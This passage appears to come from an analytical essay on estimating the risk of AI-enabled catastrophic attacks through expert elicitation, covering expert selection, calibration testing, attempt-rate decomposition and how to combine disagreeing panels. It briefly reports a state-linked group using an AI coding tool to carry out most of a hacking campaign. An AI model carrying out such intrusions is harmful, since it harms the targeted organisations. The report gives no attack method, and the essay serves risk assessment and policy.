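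More of the participants agreed about what would happen after the first nuclear explosion. In about two-thirds of cases, they rated it most likely that the war would stop at the adversary's regional nuclear use, and least likely that it would reach an American state. But nobody can check this view against experience, and the participants counted even a demonstration blast in a remote place as nuclear use.

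Governments use such estimates anyway. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Kwong and colleagues cite, American intelligence agencies in autumn 2022 put the chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew those troops in November, so the estimate can't be tested. Many forecasts of how states would respond can't be tested either, because the conditions attached to them never occur.

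### State use of AI and the first responses

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work. The Chinese government rejected the accusation.

If Anthropic identified the group correctly, this case partly answers whether states would mount AI-enabled attacks. For espionage, a modeller can then treat state use of AI as established and estimate how often it happens. The case is weak evidence about attacks meant to kill, because governments spied on each other's computers long before AI could help and rarely treat spying as an act of war. It also doesn't show whether AI led to more operations or only made existing ones cheaper.

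Unusually, the attribution came from a company, Anthropic, about two months after it detected the campaign. That was quicker than the formal attribution of WannaCry, NotPetya or SolarWinds, but some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for outsiders to check the attribution. The most visible official reaction in Washington was a congressional committee's request that Anthropic's chief executive testify. This mild response fits how governments responded to earlier cyberattacks, though a government may also have acted in secret.

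Governments have since begun to prepare for more serious incidents. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit, the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could make each government less likely to mistake an accident or a criminal attack for an act by the other. It would probably do less to stop a government that had already decided to attack.

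The closest available estimate of a crisis hotline's value comes from the nuclear panel, which considered a secure network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%, and the median superforecaster by 15%. If the chance that an AI incident leads to war were 1%, a number chosen only for illustration, the same reductions would lower it to 0.75% or 0.85%. That change is small compared with the disagreement over how likely such a war is. The reduction also depends on both sides using the link. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined.

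## Choosing experts for each question

Researchers have tested the usual criteria for choosing experts, such as reputation, qualifications and years of experience, and found them to be poor guides to whose estimates will be accurate.

### Reputation and accuracy

For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops for 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Participants rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do, then answered five to ten factual questions from their own field. Their ratings of one another closely matched their ratings of themselves, with a correlation of 0.85. In two workshops, most participants had never met, and a one-minute introduction was enough for them to rank one another.

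These rankings were only weakly related to accuracy. No workshop showed a statistically significant link, but each had at most 25 people, so a weak link could easily have gone undetected. After discussion, the more highly regarded participants were slightly more accurate in five of the six workshops. The average correlation was about 0.2, so status would explain around 4% of the variation in accuracy. The average of a group's final answers was generally at least as accurate as its most highly regarded member, and often much more accurate.

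*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the version of the Delphi method that SaferAI later used. The study asked 76 people to predict conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. Age, nationality, employer and experience made no clear difference to accuracy, and nobody had recommended the most accurate participants. Participants had named 85 men and 37 women as experts, but women in the study were better calibrated than men. Ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so 81% of the time for women and 61% for men.

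Political forecasting gives similar results. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collected correlations from 16 studies, many of them about forecasting tournaments. Forecasters' accuracy on one set of questions correlated with their accuracy on another at 0.18 to 0.75. Education and academic citation counts correlated with accuracy at 0 to 0.15. In Tetlock's study of political experts, the more famous ones were more overconfident. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined forecasts about 100 research projects and found that expertise in the field did not improve accuracy and that higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy.

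These studies suggest that once a terrorism researcher knows the main cases, further publications and prizes add little. They don't show that knowledge is useless, because they mostly compared people who already knew something about the subject.

Groups of five to nine people did about as well on the reef questions as all 58 who finished the exercise. A modeller can therefore use several small panels, each for the questions its members know about, instead of one large panel. SaferAI's cyber panel of nine was big enough by this standard, but all nine came from cybersecurity. Hemming and colleagues advise recruiting ten to twelve people, since about a quarter of their participants dropped out after the first round.

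Average accuracy also improved after discussion in all six of the earlier workshops, and people who revised a best guess about the reef usually moved closer to the truth. Discussion may not have been the cause, because some people might have improved just by thinking again. Forecasters who completed optional training were more accurate too, but this may be because keen forecasters were more likely to take it.

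### Testing the experts

Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the best judges is to test them. The best-known method is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Experts answer the real questions along with test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, and the analyst gives more weight to the experts who do well on the test questions.

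The method scores how well calibrated experts' ranges are. A well-calibrated expert who gives ten ranges, and is 90% sure of each, has about a 7% chance of missing the true value three or more times, but only a 0.2% chance of missing it five or more times. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 studies and found that only 87 of 322 experts gave ranges reasonably consistent with the true values. In one study, on invasive species in the Great Lakes, the method gave no weight to seven of the nine experts. Weighting the experts equally instead hardly changed the best estimates, but made the ranges 34% wider on average.

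Test questions need to resemble the real ones, because success on general knowledge does not predict success in a specialist field. This is difficult for rare attacks, because nobody knows the true number of attempts against which to score an answer. Organisers could instead ask about figures that will soon be published, such as how many chemical plots the next edition of the Maryland database will list, or how many accounts an AI company's next misuse report will describe. An expert who did well on these questions would have shown that they understand common plots, but they may not understand rare ones.

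Such questions also tend to have linked answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that this makes the usual score misleading. If ten test questions all concern plots inspired by Islamic State, one unexpected event could make all ten of an expert's estimates wrong, so a good expert would fail more often than the score implies.

General tests can fill part of the gap. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy across many kinds of events. Among other things, it measures how well people use base rates, a skill that respondents to Righetti's survey seemed to lack when they gave attempt rates of 1 in 1,000. It does not measure knowledge of attackers, so it is better for choosing among terrorism researchers than for replacing them.

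Organisers can also check whether an expert's answers are consistent. For example, an expert should not expect more attempts with biological weapons than with all mass-harm weapons combined. People who did well on tests of such consistency tended to be more accurate forecasters, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.50 in the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite. Closeness to the group's average answer predicted accuracy about as well, but it would be a dangerous test here. Organisers who applied it to Lugar's survey would have favoured respondents who shared the common mistake about how many countries would build nuclear weapons.

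### Matching questions to communities

The US Defense Department asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, whether anyone could anticipate catastrophic terrorism. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) found no evidence that academics were better or worse at this than other people. It recommended working on smaller, testable parts of the problem. It also distinguished motive from intent. A grandson in debt has a motive to kill his rich grandmother, but he has no intent until he decides to do it. Researchers may be able to measure motive in a population, but intent usually becomes visible only shortly before an attack.

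The table lists the people with the best evidence on each of these smaller questions. The last column lists a group that could check the answer using a different kind of evidence.

| Question | Who observes it best | Their evidence | Known error | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many people want to kill strangers on a large scale? | Nobody directly; criminologists and psychologists who study violence come closest | Interviews, case files, surveys | They mostly study people who acted | AI company analysts |
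| Which kind of weapon would attackers choose? | Terrorism scholars | Incident databases, abandoned plots | Secret plots are missing | Criminal investigators |
| How many would act this year? | Criminal investigators | Timelines from searches and interviews | Few cases, all known to the police | Terrorism scholars |
| Would better odds of success attract more attackers? | Terrorism scholars who study how plots change | Abandoned and revived plots | Past attackers had no comparable help | AI company analysts |
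| What does a particular group want, and which targets appeal to it? | Intelligence analysts, specialists in its writings | Secret reporting, statements, past targets | Inferring aims from capability; believing propaganda | Scholars of similar groups |
| How often will criminals attack for money? | Cybersecurity and AI company analysts | Counts of incidents and accounts | Counts rise when detection improves | Criminologists |
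| Would a government attack, or sponsor an attack? | Specialists on its leadership | Archives, speeches, past decisions | Assuming leaders see the costs as the analyst does | Superforecasters |
| Would the victim's government name the attacker? | Intelligence and cyber investigators | Past attributions | Failures get little publicity | Former officials |
| Would it retaliate or escalate? | Scholars of international relations | Past crises, war games | Few comparable cases | Former officials, superforecasters |

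For targets, specialists can rank the options and leave the analyst to infer the group's preferences, which spares them from having to give probabilities.

Having superforecasters check specialists' estimates is much less useful if both groups rely on the same evidence, such as a single court file. Superforecasters read what the specialists publish, so they are better at spotting an implausible number than a false report.

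### Splitting an attempt rate

Suppose a modeller wants to estimate the attempt rate for a biological attack intended to kill thousands, among everyone able to mount one. A month of serious work counts as an attempt. The modeller could ask experts about the three shares used to calculate that rate and add a fourth question about AI.

| Question | Who answers | What they need to know about AI |
|---|---|---|
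| Of each million able people, how many seriously want to kill strangers? | Criminologists and psychologists | Assume no useful help from AI |
| What share of those would choose a mass-harm weapon of this kind? | Terrorism scholars | Assume no useful help from AI |
| What share of those would start an attempt this year? | Criminal investigators | Assume no useful help from AI |
| By what factor would attempts rise if success looked likelier? | Terrorism scholars, with company analysts as a check | What AI can do, who can use it, and what attackers believe about it |

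Each share has to refer to the people left after the previous question. An investigator might think that 10% of all people with violent intentions act within a year, but that only 2% of those who want a biological weapon do, because such a weapon takes longer to prepare. Using the 10% would make the estimated attempt rate five times too high.

For the fourth question, the organisers should describe the AI's capability in plain terms so that a terrorism scholar doesn't have to interpret a benchmark. They could write, for example, that half of trained novices would finish the laboratory work with AI's help, compared with one in ten without it. They should also say whether companies block requests for such help and whether a model that anyone can download would do as well. Everyone on the panel should get the same description, preferably for two or three levels of capability. Otherwise, respondents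 will use their own impressions, which may be out of date, as they were in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of biologists and superforecasters.

What attackers believe about AI should be a separate part of the description, since it may differ from what AI can do.

Splitting the question does not guarantee a more precise answer. Suppose each of the four answers could be too high or too low by a factor of 3. At the same level of confidence, their product could be wrong by a factor of 9 if the errors are unrelated, or 81 if they all go in the same direction. *Sequential refined partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (Werner et al., 2018) proposes a way for experts to judge how strongly uncertain quantities are linked, using terrorism insurance as its example. Having different communities answer the four questions may make the errors less related, because one person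 who exaggerates how many people are violent will probably also exaggerate how many of them act.

### Two communities that disagree

In a hypothetical example, the organisers ask both terrorism scholars and criminal investigators the three questions that assume no help from AI. These are the two groups' median answers.

| | Scholars | Investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Want to kill strangers, per million able people | 1,000 | 500 |
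| Would choose this kind of weapon | 1 in 100 | 1 in 250 |
| Would start an attempt this year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Disagreements by a factor of only two or two and a half at each step multiply into a tenfold gap. The modeller could shrink the gap to a factor of two by using the scholars' answer on the choice of weapon and the investigators' answer on how many act. The result would then be 0.05 or 0.025 per million, depending on whose figure for violent intentions is right.

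This works only if both groups define each step the same way. If the investigators count someone as choosing a biological weapon only once that person has bought equipment, they will give a low share for that step and a high one for the next. Combining their high share for the next step with the scholars' share for the first, which uses a looser definition, would overstate the risk. The organisers should agree definitions with both groups before anyone gives a number.

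If the steps don't match, the modeller has to combine the totals. Suppose AI makes one million people able to mount the attack and each attempt has a 20% chance of success. The last column assumes that the prospect of success doubles the number of attempts.

| Method | Attempts per million per year | Yearly risk of a successful attack | Yearly risk if attempts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.055 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
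| Geometric mean | 0.032 | 0.63% | 1.3% |
| Separate reporting | 0.01 and 0.1 | 0.2% and 2% | 0.4% and 4% |

A company that adds an expensive safeguard whenever the risk is above 1% would add it under the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, it would do so only if it also expected attempts to double. Without that expectation, the decision would depend on which mean the company used, and few readers of the final report would notice.

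The arithmetic mean works when one community is right and the other is wrong, but nobody knows which. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of an attack is halfway between 0.2% and 2%. The geometric mean works as a best guess when both communities are somewhat wrong and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Even then, it gives the middle of the plausible range, while expected harm depends on the average across that range. If the two answers are one standard deviation below and above the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale, the average attempt rate is about 0.06 per million, close to the arithmetic mean of the two answers.

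However, the arithmetic mean is very sensitive to mistakes. If nine respondents answer 0.01 per million and a tenth misreads the question and answers 1,000, the arithmetic mean is 100, while the geometric mean is 0.03 and the median is 0.01. A sensible compromise is to hold a discussion to clear up misunderstandings, take the median within each community, and then take the arithmetic mean of those medians. The report should show both medians beside the result.

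Combining ranges needs similar care. Suppose the scholars' 90% range is 0.02 to 0.5 and the investigators' is 0.002 to 0.05. Averaging the ends gives 0.011 to 0.275. The top of this range is 25 times the bottom, the same ratio as in each community's own range, so it doesn't reflect the disagreement between them. If the modeller instead treats each community's whole distribution as equally likely to be right, the range is about 0.003 to 0.35, and the top is roughly 120 times the bottom. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that averaging the ends of ranges instead of whole distributions makes predictions worse, especially when all experts have equal weight.

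### Who accepts the invitation

Booker and colleagues define an expert as someone whose peers recognise their knowledge, and suggest asking a well-connected insider to help find them. They also warn against inviting only people the organisers already know. The reef study suggests that peer recommendations have a similar weakness, since peers overlooked the best judges and favoured men. Organisers could fill some places through recommendations and others through an open call, followed by a test.

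Refusals can skew a panel even when the invitations are balanced. Serving intelligence analysts may need permission to take part, investigators may have cases before a court, and a company's lawyers may object to its analysts giving estimates. The people with the most recent evidence are therefore among the most likely to be missing. A partial remedy is to ask everyone who declines for a single anonymous estimate and compare these estimates with the panel's.

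Turnout also affects the result if the organisers average everyone together. Suppose they invite 20 people who would each answer 0.1 per million and 20 who would each answer 0.01. If 15 of the higher group and 5 of the lower group accept, the geometric mean is 0.056 per million. If the turnout is reversed, it is 0.018. Calculating a figure for each group before combining them removes this threefold difference.

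Experts may also have a professional stake in the answer, as the biologists in Boddie's survey did. Someone who sells protection against attacks benefits from a high estimate, while an employee of a company about to release an AI model benefits from a low one. Booker and colleagues describe how respondents may shift their answers to win the organisers' approval. An expert might therefore give a higher figure to an organisation known for warning about AI than to an AI developer. Keeping experts anonymous to the organisers as well as the public would reduce this pressure. Organisers could also ask experts to declare their interests and publish separate medians for those with opposite stakes.

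An expert's nationality could easily affect predictions about governments, even though it made no difference to predictions about a coral reef. American scholars can share mistaken assumptions about China, just as Soviet scientists did about the United States. A panel on a crisis between two countries should include specialists from both and from a third, although experts in some countries cannot safely say what they think their government would do.

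Age is a better reason to balance a panel than to select particular experts. In Boddie's survey, older respondents gave higher odds of a biological attack, but in the reef study no age group was clearly more accurate than another. A panel of mostly retired officials could therefore give a higher estimate that is no more accurate.

### Leaving intent out

A modeller may decide that no panel can estimate intent well enough. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, warned in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) that on some topics no expert knows enough to make informed predictions. Colson and Cooke cite Morgan in saying that such expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. JASON argued that nobody can validate a predictive model of events that have never happened, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated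 model.

The alternative is to report the risk if someone attempts an attack. In the example, the modeller would say that an able attacker has a 20% chance of success and leave out how many people would try. Laboratory trials and tests of AI systems can inform that estimate, which does not depend on guesses about motives such as hatred or despair. A developer can still use the estimate to see whether a new safeguard makes attacks harder.

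A 20% chance per attempt implies a very different risk if there is one attempt a year than if there is one a century. A government choosing between protection against epidemics and protection against ransomware attacks needs to know how often people will try to cause each. Readers given only the per-attempt figure will assume their own attempt rate, probably without saying so. The figure also leaves out any effect AI has on the number of attempts.

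Conditional reporting is better when it includes the attempt rate at which the decision would change. With one million able people and a 20% chance of success, the yearly risk reaches the 1% limit at 0.05 attempts per million, or one attempt every 20 years. Experts then only need to judge whether the true rate is above or below that. The scholars' median is above it and the investigators' median is below it, so they still disagree, but they know which disagreement matters to the decision. If the limit were 5%, both medians would be on the same side and the disagreement would not affect the decision.

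### Belief and plausibility

Readers may not be able to tell from a probability how little its author knows. Weighting the two communities' distributions equally gives a probability of about 40% that the attempt rate is above 0.05 per million. Strong evidence on both sides could produce that figure, but so could almost no evidence.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends two additional measures from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against the claim. Lohn's example is a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. Someone who judges only by the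 three visible sides would give a probability of 1/3.

The same approach can describe the two communities. Suppose the scholars divide their judgment on whether the rate is above 0.05 into 30% evidence for, 10% against and 60% ignorance, and the investigators into 2%, 38% and 60%. Dempster's rule, a standard formula for combining independent evidence, gives a belief of 22% and a plausibility of 63%. Yager's rule, which counts conflict between the experts as further ignorance, gives 20% and 67%. From either result, a minister would learn that there is some evidence on both sides and that much of the question is open.

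The results depend heavily on how the analyst collects the answers. In another of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. If the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, the combined belief is 32%. If the analyst treats them as evidence against a catastrophe, the combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. Experts therefore have to state their ignorance directly. Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, which is not the case when scholars and investigators read the same court files.

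Lohn acknowledges that different rules can produce strange and varied results, and that people have had more practice at estimating probabilities. The main benefit may come from also asking every expert how strong the evidence is for and against a claim, which takes little effort and doesn't require combining the answers with a formula.

### The need for a number

Murray and colleagues argue that companies and regulators need numbers both to decide whether to release an AI system and to enforce limits on risk. American aviation rules, for example, require that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

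The comparison with aviation is only partly fair, because aviation regulators can draw on a vast record of flights and component tests. But refusing to give a number doesn't remove the need to judge the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and halves the risk of an attack that would cost $10 billion. It is worth buying if the yearly risk without it is above 1%. A company deciding whether to buy it therefore acts as if the risk were above or below 1%, whether or not it has made an estimate.

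The modeller should keep each community's estimate as well as the combined figure used for the decision. If the scholars are right about attempt rates, and AI does not change them, the yearly risk is 2% and the safeguard saves $50 million a year more than it costs. If the investigators are right, the risk is 0.2% and the safeguard loses $40 million a year. If each community is equally likely to be right, buying the safeguard gains $5 million a year on average. A company that knew which community was right would gain $25 million a year on average, because it would buy the safeguard only if the scholars were right.

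Finding out would therefore be worth up to $20 million a year, which can't be seen from the pooled figure of 1.1%. Morgan advises against treating elicitation as a cheap alternative to research in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. Part of the $20 million could pay for a long-term study of the people behind flagged accounts.
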